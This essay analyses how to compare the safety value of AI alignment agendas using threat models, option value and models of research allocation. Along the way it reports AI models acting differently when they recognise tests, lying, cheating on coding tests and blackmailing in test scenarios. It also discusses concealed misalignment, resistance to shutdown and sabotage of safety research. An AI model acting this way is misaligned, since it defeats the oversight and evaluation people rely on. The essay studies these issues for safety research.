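# Why the safety value of competing AI alignment agendas is hard to compare

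## What it would mean for a research agenda to be over-rewarded

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. A research agenda in this field is a line of work with a shared aim, shared methods and an account of how it would make AI safer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, covers about 70 agendas. These agendas draw on the same funders and recruits, and researchers disagree about whether the share each one gets matches the good it does. Much of that disagreement concerns interpretability, evaluations and theory.

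### Three agendas

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. They generally hope that overseers who can read a model's internals will catch a deceptive model even when its behaviour looks fine. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic was testing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) on a pair of contrasting prompts, derived a direction that tracked this recognition, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared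 at a rate of about 8%.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. METR, a non-profit evaluator, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the model's "time horizon", which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Such tests reduce risk if they reveal a model's dangerous abilities early enough for developers and regulators to add security measures or hold back a release. Arb Research says that regulation isn't possible without evaluations.

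Theory work is mathematical or conceptual research on agents, learning and alignment that does not depend on experiments with current models. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, for example, studies how to design an agent that would not resist shutdown. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probability of an early shutdown when choosing what to do, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent one. Theorists hope to find conditions that any safe design must meet, and to find them before anyone builds the systems that need them.

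### The charge and the reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the best-known version of the charge that some research is over-rewarded in *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in late 2024. He calls the problem "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard but has no results to show, and she leaves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He produces small but tangible results, and his funders keep paying him. His progress is easy to see, although its effect on human survival is hard to measure. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that yield visible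 results, regardless of how much those problems matter.

Wentworth concedes that, under this model, the easy problems could also be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob therefore explains how a field could misallocate its effort but doesn't show that alignment research has done so. To argue that it has, Wentworth relies on older posts that criticise particular agendas.

*A rocket interpretability analogy* gives a milder explanation for interpretability's popularity: researchers can define a project clearly, make progress and quickly learn whether it worked, which is not true of most directions that might help align very capable systems. Wei Dai adds in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that problems company leaders and policymakers struggle to understand tend to be hard for researchers and funders too, and so attract little work.

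But visible results also help a field correct itself. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many separate features in the hope that each one matches a single concept. The team at first judged its progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the activations. It learned little from improvements in that score and more from tasks with a clear outcome. For instance, the team had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not. The team cut back the work, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without such tasks.

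Theory offers fewer chances of this kind. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but that they evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which is a weaker check. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay went further and argued that much of what it calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems.

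The sparse autoencoder episode gives some support to both camps. The DeepMind team thought the field had invested more in the technique, which produced plenty of publishable work, than its usefulness justified. The team corrected for this by cutting back, but that moved effort from one interpretability method to others. Comparing interpretability methods with each other doesn't show how interpretability compares with theory.

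### Counterfactual, average and marginal value

To settle the charge one needs a measure of value. The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it:

V = E[harm without the work] − E[harm with the work]

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. V can be negative. Dai argues that it may be negative for work on well-understood safety problems, because leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they do not see. A commenter replied that leaders seem quite willing to go ahead with known problems unsolved, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident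 involving xAI's chatbot Grok. If the commenter is right, solving a familiar problem does little to hasten deployment, and Dai's reason for a negative value is much weaker.

A result's counterfactual value differs from its total contribution, which includes harm that other people would have prevented anyway. Suppose a team invents a way to detect sabotage by AI agents. Developers use it for ten years, and each month of use lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Its total contribution is about 1.2 percentage points. Now suppose a second team would have found the same method six months later. Only the first six months of use depend on the first team, so the counterfactual value is about 0.06 points, a twentieth of the total. It could be much larger if a developer releases a dangerous model during those six months, or if the second team does other useful work instead.

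Work is replaceable to the extent that someone else would have done it anyway. How crowded an agenda is gives a rough indication of how replaceable its work is. Arb Research lists 44 outputs in a single year for sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. It lists six for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, and estimates that three people work on it full-time. Someone else will probably soon publish a close substitute for any one paper on sparse autoencoders. The same cannot be assumed of a result in the learning-theoretic agenda, though a result that nobody else would have found may still not be useful.

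An agenda's average value is its total counterfactual value divided by the units of money or labour spent on it. Its marginal value is the counterfactual value of the next unit. One agenda can have a higher average value than another but a lower marginal value. Suppose an agenda has 100 researchers who together lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, an average of 0.02 points each. Its best ideas already have people working on them, and one more researcher would add 0.001 points. A smaller agenda has five researchers who together lower the chance by 0.05 points, an average of 0.01 each, and a sixth would add 0.005. The large agenda has the higher total and average value, but the next researcher would do five times as much good in the small one. In other cases the next researcher could do more good in the large agenda, since a small agenda may be small because it has few promising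 openings.

### The test for over-reward

An agenda's reward is what its researchers receive for their work: funding, jobs, publication and recognition. Write H(a, b) for expected harm when agenda A receives a units of reward and agenda B receives b. A is over-rewarded relative to B if moving one unit from A to B would reduce expected harm:

H(a − 1, b + 1) < H(a, b)

Whether an agenda is over-rewarded depends on which agenda it is compared with. Interpretability could be over-rewarded relative to theory and under-rewarded relative to evaluations. Deciding whether one unit of resources should move between two agendas also does not settle how many more should. The test does not depend on which agenda has achieved more so far.

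The test concerns reward, and reward does not turn into research at a fixed rate. An extra grant for theory lowers expected harm only if someone able to do the work takes it up. Wentworth thinks the central problems require roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and that the field's usual recruits fall short. If so, money moved to theory this year might achieve little, however important the problems are. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) discusses the same practical difficulty for science in general, where scientists cannot easily switch methods. Expected harm also depends on one's threat model (a specific account of how AI would cause catastrophe) and on the option value of keeping a small agenda going so that it can expand later. It may take years to learn whether a given unit of reward helped.

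Competition for reward can spread researchers well or badly across approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that scientists who want credit can do better as a group than scientists who each back the most promising approach. Suppose a field has ten researchers and two methods. Method 1 has a 60% chance of success as long as at least four people work on it. Method 2's chance rises by 10 percentage points with each researcher, up to 30%. If everyone works on method 1, the field has a 60% chance of success. Now suppose the members of each successful team share a prize equally. With all ten on method 1, each expects 6% of a prize, while anyone who leaves to work alone on method 2 expects 10%. People move until the split is seven to three, and the chance that at least one method works rises to 72%, if the two succeed or fail independently. But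 if the community values success by method 2 at only half a prize, because the result is harder to show, the first person to leave would expect only 5%, less than the 6% for staying, so nobody leaves. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* also raises the worry that scientists who seek glory have a motive for fraud. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* adds that the spread of effort depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. In alignment, those institutions would include funders.

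### Shared results

Many results depend on several research agendas, which makes it unclear how much credit each deserves. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, Anthropic's alignment tests and the steering from its interpretability work together revealed the 8% rate. Suppose that neither would have revealed it alone. Removing either one would then lose the whole finding, so each has a counterfactual value equal to that of the whole finding, and the two values add up to twice what the finding is worth.

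The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Here it gives half the credit to the tests and half to the interpretability team. If a second interpretability team could have done the same steering, the finding would survive the loss of either team, so each team's counterfactual value would be zero, even though the finding would be lost if both teams were absent. The Shapley shares would then be two thirds for the tests and one sixth for each team. Theorists might also claim a share, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and under observation. No one knows whether anyone at Anthropic would have been suspicious of a perfect score without that theoretical tradition.

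The test for over-reward depends on the effect of one more unit of reward, which Shapley shares do not measure. They are still a reasonable way to divide a prize, because they add up to the total.

### How staff and money now divide

Two public counts from 2025 roughly estimate staffing in full-time equivalents. Arb Research gives a range for most agendas, and the first column of figures below shows the sums of those ranges. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) assigns each organisation it lists to one category and estimates its technical staff. The second column shows the total technical staff of active organisations in the relevant categories.

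| Agenda | Arb Research, sum of ranges | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 384–934 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 361 or more | 100 |
| Theory | 14–73, with no figure for agent foundations | 12 |

By either count, interpretability and evaluations each employ several times as many people as theory, but the absolute numbers are less reliable. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and lists some people under several entries, so its sums count them more than once. Its low estimates for interpretability and evaluations alone add up to more than the roughly 600 technical staff in the entire *Growth Analysis*. Arb Research also says that it mostly captures work on problems "you can write a paper on already", so its count would leave out theory that has little to show. According to Wentworth, such theory goes unfunded for the same reason.

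The *Growth Analysis* has the opposite fault. Its author worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published outputs, and describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. It lists 40 staff at Anthropic, all under interpretability, and puts Google DeepMind's 30 in a miscellaneous category. Commenters thought both companies' numbers were too low. One noticed that the author had always revised the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher.

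The agendas rank in a similar order by number of papers, with interpretability further ahead of the rest. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 were on interpretability, 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations and 27 on agent foundations, the study of what agency and goals are. Another 286 were on attacking models to find their weaknesses, which Arb Research treats as a kind of evaluation. Conference figures leave out the reports and blog posts in which evaluators and theorists publish much of their work.

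Money is harder to divide by agenda. Several large funders plan steep increases for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest of them, is more than doubling its AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy directed $89 million to reducing AI risk from 2018 through 2025, and its total had reached $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million. The OpenAI Foundation has announced $130 million in grants and intends to give $1 billion across all its causes. Technical staff is growing more slowly, at about 21% a year according to the *Growth Analysis*, so people may now be scarcer than grants.

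None of these totals is broken down by agenda. They include policy work and training programmes, and they count some dollars twice because funders give through one another. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which employ many of the interpretability researchers. Arb Research does not compile funding figures. It lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly" and names no funders for several theory agendas.

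Better records could narrow all of these gaps, because grants and jobs can be tracked. But those records wouldn't show how much harm to expect if the same grants and jobs were divided differently, and nobody has measured that.

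## Theory: how threat models and option value change the ranking

Two funders who agree on what each agenda would achieve in any given future can still disagree about which should get the next grant if they expect different futures. They can also agree that a research programme will probably fail but disagree about whether to keep it going. Economists and philosophers of science have built formal models of such choices. A funder can use these models to work out which estimates matter most, though the models can't supply the missing measurements of value.

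### Three threat models and who holds them

The most hopeful threat model is that AI systems will fail in ways that testers can see and developers can fix. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives evidence for it in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early in 2025 he wrote a nervous internal memo because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) were lying, cheating on coding tests and blackmailing people in test scenarios. He now thinks the memo aged badly. Anthropic measures alignment mainly with an automated audit, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave, for instance by threatening it with shutdown, and another model judges the result. On this audit, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. Leike credits simple remedies, such as adding training data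 aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, which cut the rate of that behaviour to almost zero.

Leike concedes that this was alignment "on easy mode", because researchers could still read and understand what the models produced. But he thinks developers only need to build a model that does alignment research about as well as people do, and that people will be able to check its work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

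Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, worries about misalignment that a model conceals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he agrees that current models are quite well aligned. But the misaligned models that researchers had found were easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning and fell for fake scenarios. He expects later models to hide misalignment better. He is most concerned about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because they reward gathering resources and power. Enough of this training could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, which would behave well during training so that the training did not change those goals. Tests of behaviour would then miss the problem. Hubinger sees no equivalent reason why reading a model's internals must get harder, since a more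 capable model can fake good behaviour more convincingly but may be no better at avoiding thoughts about the deception.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the alignment theorist Nate Soares predicts a jump he calls the "sharp left turn", in which AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training but their alignment fails to carry over. Methods that worked on earlier models would stop working. In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed the research proposals of the day and argued that the field was neglecting this problem. Someone who expects such a jump has reason to favour theory, because a result about agents in general might still hold afterwards.

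### One table with three winners

Every number in the table below is invented. The "visible failure", "concealment" and "jump" columns show how much harm, in arbitrary units, the next $10 million spent on each agenda would avert if that threat model were true. The last three columns show each agenda's expected value for people with different credences, or degrees of belief, in the three threat models. The credences are listed in the same order as the threat models.

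| Agenda (invented values) | Visible failure | Concealment | Jump | Credences 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | Credences 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | Credences 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.85 | **2.7** | 1.6 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 1 | 0 | **3.3** | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Theory | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | **3.3** |

For example, evaluations are worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.3 to someone who mostly expects visible failure. Each agenda ranks first under one set of credences, although the values stay the same. With these numbers, evaluations beat theory whenever visible failure is more likely than the jump, regardless of the probability of concealment. So by the test for over-reward, one person can correctly conclude, given their credences, that evaluations are over-rewarded relative to theory, while another with different credences correctly concludes the opposite.

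People also dispute the values. Hubinger says that if developers need only train away the failures they can detect, alignment is like building a steam engine, and he doesn't expect us to fail in that case. But the essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that we would probably still die unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. Finding a failure does little good if nobody fixes it. If developers fixed only half the failures that testers found, evaluations would be worth 2.5 under visible failure instead of 5. The person with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then value evaluations at 1.8, just below interpretability at 1.85.

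The table also assumes that exactly one of the threat models is true. A real system might fail visibly in small matters while concealing its larger aims, and then an agenda's value in one column would depend on how well another agenda had succeeded.

### What evidence could change the credences

Two years of evidence clearly changed only the lowest of Hubinger's three estimates of misalignment risk. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself create a catastrophically misaligned model. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out misaligned "personas", or characters that the model can play, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks. Developers then built much larger models and pre-training still produced predictors without goals of their own, so he lowered the first estimate to 1–5%. Misaligned personas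 did appear, but only ones that were easy to detect. Developers had done so little training on long real-world tasks that he had learned almost nothing about that risk, and it remained his greatest concern.

Other researchers have changed their views much more. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected. He still thinks much will stop working once models are far beyond human ability.

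Some of this disagreement is about which predictions a threat model makes. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso argued that the older case for doom had wrongly predicted that AI would pass the human range almost at once and would look like ruthless optimisation. Since progress has been gradual, he wrote, developers can fail many times and learn from it, and each well-aligned model can help supervise a slightly stronger successor.

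Hubinger agreed that no single new model was likely to gain the power to take over directly, but he worried that models would sabotage safety research. Developers will probably use each model to design the next, and a misaligned model could align its successor to itself. It might do this simply by reversing the sign of a few experimental results, which takes little reasoning that a monitor could catch. On this account, gradual progress is evidence against a sudden takeover but only weak evidence against hidden sabotage.

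The two sides disagreed on how to measure the gap between one model and the next, which matters if the weaker model is to supervise the stronger. Hubinger thought the gap was growing, because METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue both rise exponentially. Another commenter replied that scales built from benchmark scores rise in a straight line, and that the logarithm of an exponential is also a straight line.

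Evidence can weaken the case for one agenda without helping to choose between the others. The person in the table has credences of 0.2 in visible failure, 0.6 in concealment and 0.2 in the jump. Suppose researchers search a new model's internals for concealed misalignment, using a tool that would find it half the time and never raises a false alarm. They find nothing, which is half as likely under concealment as under either of the other threat models, so the credence in concealment falls from 0.6 to 0.43. A second, independent search also finds nothing, which lowers it to 0.27 and leaves visible failure and the jump at 0.36 each. Interpretability's expected value has now dropped from 2.7 to 1.64, while evaluations and theory have both risen from 1.6 to 2.09. The searches have weakened the case for more interpretability, but they don't help choose between evaluations and theory, because a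 clean result is equally likely under visible failure and the jump.

Anthropic has done something a little like this. Leike reports that during the development of Claude Opus 4.5, his team found and removed a dataset that had made the model much better at recognising tests. If the model had been behaving well only when it noticed a test, removing the dataset should have made it misbehave more. Instead, it became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Anthropic was also improving its alignment training over the same months, so the comparison isn't clean. The result is still evidence against concealment in that model, but it has hardly any bearing on the jump.

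The jump scenario is hard to test because, until the jump happens, it looks the same as visible failure. Developers find problems in their models and fix them, and the fixes hold. Concealment looks like this too once models conceal well enough. A long record of good test results therefore can't distinguish the three scenarios, and it might not be possible to tell them apart until a catastrophe happens.

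Quintin Pope, a critic of Soares, denies that the evidence has to come so late. Arguments for a sharp left turn often appeal to human evolution, which produced brains whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could improve them. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this happened for reasons specific to evolution, and that the analogy with AI training is bad. In a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he adds that researchers can already experiment on the likely sources of sudden gains in ability, such as systems that learn as they explore. He expects alignment techniques mostly to survive those gains. If he is right about the experiments, their results could already raise or lower credence in a sharp left turn. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025), traces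 part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn on their own and how much under supervision. That would make tests on more autonomous systems especially informative.

To study concealment, Hubinger recommends "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. He thinks researchers can probably now use them to reproduce the problem of long real-world tasks before it arises in a commercial model. Because researchers know what misalignment they put in, they can check whether a method finds it. But a model organism shows only that a problem can occur, so researchers need a further argument to conclude that it will.

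The person with credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 expects 2.7 from spending $10 million on interpretability. If they could learn which threat model was true before spending, they would pick the best agenda in each case and expect 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.4. Waiting for better evidence could raise the expected value by up to 1.7, provided that the evidence arrives in time and the agenda it favours still has people who can use the money.

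### The option to expand later

A small example shows how much the option value of keeping an agenda alive can matter. Suppose a research programme costs 10 and has a 5% chance of yielding 100. Its expected net value is 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so a funder who must decide at once should turn it down.

Now suppose that a pilot study costs 0.5. It gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the full programme would succeed or fail, and the funder pays for the full programme only if the pilot is positive. The chance that the programme would succeed and the pilot is positive is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The chance that it would fail and the pilot is positive anyway is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. So the funder pays the 10 with probability 0.23 and receives the 100 with probability 0.04, and the plan is worth

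0.04 × 100 − 0.23 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.2

Even after a positive pilot, the programme has only a 17% chance of success. That is enough, because it breaks even at 10%.

The plan's value depends heavily on the pilot's accuracy and timing. If the pilot is right less than about 71% of the time, the plan's net value is negative. If the result has only a 30% chance of arriving early enough to act on, the plan is worth 0.3 × (4 − 2.3) − 0.5 = 0.01, or about zero. Measured research delays and AI timelines would help a funder judge whether 30% is realistic.

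Keeping an existing group of researchers together can also have option value. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evidence will favour theory within five years. In that case, expanding the agenda would be worth 10 units if a working group still exists and 4 if somebody has to train a new one first. Keeping the group together is therefore worth up to 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 units, plus the value of anything it discovers in the meantime.

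Automated research could reduce that figure, because there would be less reason to keep a human group going if an AI system could do the theory when it was needed. Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people should still work on its hardest parts, because otherwise they won't know what they want the system to do or be able to judge how well it does it. A race between developers might also leave too little time to do everything at the end.

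### Weitzman's rule for search

A funder with several uncertain projects also has to decide which to try first. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the odds of each possible reward, what it costs to open the box and how long she must wait to see inside. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

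Weitzman illustrates this with two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and takes one period, and it will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The best plan still starts with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has the higher average return. A company can expect 56.3 if it begins with omega, compared with 55.9 if it begins with alpha.

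If omega succeeds, the company stops and never pays for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. A company that starts with alpha and gets 55 will still find omega worth trying, so it will often pay for both. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

To rank the boxes, Weitzman gives each one a "reservation price". This is the guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has found a reward larger than the reservation price of every box still closed. Solving his equation for the two technologies gives about 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega. When a box holds either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, and waiting costs nothing,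 the reservation price is

z = (pR − c) / p = R − c/p

where c is the cost of opening it and the expected net gain, pR − c, is positive. Of two boxes with the same expected net gain, Pandora should open the less likely one first. Say that one agenda has a 50% chance of yielding 30, another has a 10% chance of yielding 150, and each costs 5. Both have an expected net gain of 10, but their reservation prices are 20 and 100, so the long shot goes first.

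This seems to favor starting on theory early, but the advantage can be slight (less than 1% in Weitzman's own example). It also depends on assumptions that Weitzman calls unrealistic even for ordinary research, and several of them fit alignment badly.

In the Pandora's box model, a searcher learns what a box is worth by opening it. A theorist, though, can finish a proof without knowing whether it will help with a system that nobody has built yet. A developer might also adopt a safety method without finding out whether it works. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies a searcher who may take a box without opening it, and finds that this option can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

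A deadline can reverse the ranking. Weitzman notes that if the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. The same holds if it has only two periods, because developing alpha and then omega takes three periods, and omega alone takes two. More generally, he expects a deadline to favour safer projects. So a 5% chance of a theoretical breakthrough might justify an early start if the field has thirty years but not if it has three.

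Pandora can also leave a box closed for as long as she likes and find it unchanged. But a research group that loses its funding breaks up, and its members take other jobs and forget what they never wrote down. This gives a funder a reason to spend a little on an agenda earlier than the rule would suggest.

Other departures from the model favour agendas that produce something useful during the search. Pandora collects nothing until she stops searching, whereas developers can use today's evaluations while theorists work on better methods. Weitzman says that a low-cost, low-risk project can deserve to go first if it yields modest benefits during the search, even if the searcher is unlikely to choose it in the end. Pandora also keeps only her best reward, but tests and interpretability tools can complement each other, as they did on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Her boxes are independent, whereas an alignment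 experiment that makes concealment look more likely changes the expected value of every agenda in the table. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour a box whose contents reveal something about the others, but he found no simple rule for how much to favour it.

His model also leaves out the pilot study, because Pandora cannot partly open a box and then stop. He offered the rule as a rough guide to planning. It is probably an even rougher guide for alignment, but a low chance of success is still not enough reason to put a project last.

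### Zollman's models of temporary diversity

Weitzman's model has a single searcher, but in a research field many people choose for themselves and learn from one another's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated such communities using a model from economics. Each scientist chooses between two methods. Everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the scientists are unsure whether its rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with random credences that B is better. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they think is better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

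Zollman (2007) found that communities whose members saw fewer of their colleagues' results were more likely to settle on the better method, though they took longer. When everyone sees everything, a run of unlucky results with the better method can persuade the whole community to drop it. Nobody then produces more data about it, so nobody discovers the mistake. When scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some keep using the better method long enough for its advantage to show. The community benefits when its members disagree for a while and then converge.

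Medical researchers may have converged too soon when they rejected the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the theory. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about thirty years later and won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

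Zollman's result about communication holds only in a narrow range of cases. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with other settings. With ten scientists, the advantage of limited contact shrank to less than 2 percentage points when method B succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. When 100 scientists all saw each other's results, the community settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. When each saw the results of only two neighbours, the community settled on the better method in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

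Limited contact between researchers helps most when a community is small, the data are sparse and the methods are hard to tell apart. Alignment theory fits that description fairly well, but losing information also does the most harm under these conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies: scientists stubborn enough to continue with an unpromising method, scientists who sometimes try the method they think worse, or stricter standards for how much data a conclusion needs. In all the models they discuss, a community needs a period of diversity. A funder can provide one by paying a few people to pursue an unpopular agenda and letting everybody share results.

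Alignment violates these assumptions too, most seriously because it lacks a clear payoff signal. In Zollman's simulations, each use of a method succeeds or fails, and the results are evidence about the success rate that matters. An alignment researcher can count how often a method works on current models. But if concealment or the jump is the true threat model, that count doesn't measure the success rate that matters, and collecting more of this data will only make the community more confident in its mistake.

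The deadline also matters. Zollman measures whether a community ends up with the right answer, however long it takes. If AI developers will make the decisive choices after 100 rounds, a community with a 99.12% success rate in 20 rounds is far more useful than one that needs 1,977. The simulated scientists can also return to an abandoned method in any round without any setback, such as faded skills.

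Automated research could also reduce diversity. A commenter on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one AI model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, they would tend to make the same errors of judgement, with nobody independent to catch them. More copies would speed up the work without adding the disagreement that Zollman's communities need.

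### Whether option value proves too much

A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify funding anything. Almost any idea has some small chance of mattering, almost any study might teach something, and the possible benefit is enormous if human survival is at stake.

A pilot has option value only if its result could change a decision. Suppose the programme in the pilot example had a 1% chance of success instead of 5%, with everything else unchanged. A positive pilot would then raise the chance to only about 4%, below the 10% at which the programme breaks even. The funder would turn the programme down whatever the pilot found, so the pilot would have no option value and would waste 0.5. A pilot also has to come early enough to inform the decision, and it has to be accurate enough, because one that is right half the time gives the funder no information.

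An enormous payoff does not by itself raise an agenda's rank either, because competing agendas can claim the same payoff. When every agenda has the same payoff R, Weitzman's reservation price is R − c/p, where c is an agenda's cost and p is its probability of success. The ranking then depends only on the probability of success per dollar. Raising R may persuade a funder to spend more in total, but it does not change the order. Higher costs and longer delays both move an agenda down.

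Options also compete for money and staff. Twenty pilots at 0.5 each cost as much as one full programme, and the people who run them could be doing other work. Since the benefit of diversity is temporary, a funder who supports an agenda as an option should be able to say which results would lead them to expand or end that support, and by when. If an agenda's supporters would treat every outcome as a reason to continue, it has no option value in this sense, though it might still deserve money for its direct results.

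The objection still partly applies to theory. Nobody knows how often an early result in alignment theory correctly predicts whether the full programme would help, because no theoretical programme has yet been tested on the systems it was meant for. The 80% in the example is a guess, and at 70% the same pilot would not be worth running.

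## Studies of past science: how long research takes to prove its worth

In fields older than alignment, enough time has passed to see which early research proved useful. In the 1960s, two US government agencies each tried to measure this by tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Hindsight and TRACES

The first study, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covered 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Minuteman missile, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Wherever they could, teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job. They listed what was new and traced it back to "events", each one a novel idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events and classed 91% as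 technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research meant to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES, studied the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). Its researchers classed about 70% of the key events as "non-mission" research, meaning work done without special regard for its use.

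| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly upgrades | Five new civilian technologies |
| Earliest events counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

The look-back period explains part of the gap. Hindsight's teams counted only work done after the Second World War, so they could look back at most about 20 years. They found that directed basic research reached a weapon about nine years after someone conceived it, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study with a 20-year window will miss most research that takes that long. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

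The timings in TRACES allow a rough check on how much the window matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Suppose 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented timing. A 20-year window would keep 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, lowering the non-mission share from 70% to 53%. A ten-year window would lower it to 48%. Both shares are far above 0.3%, so most of the gap must come from the choice of cases and the rules for counting.

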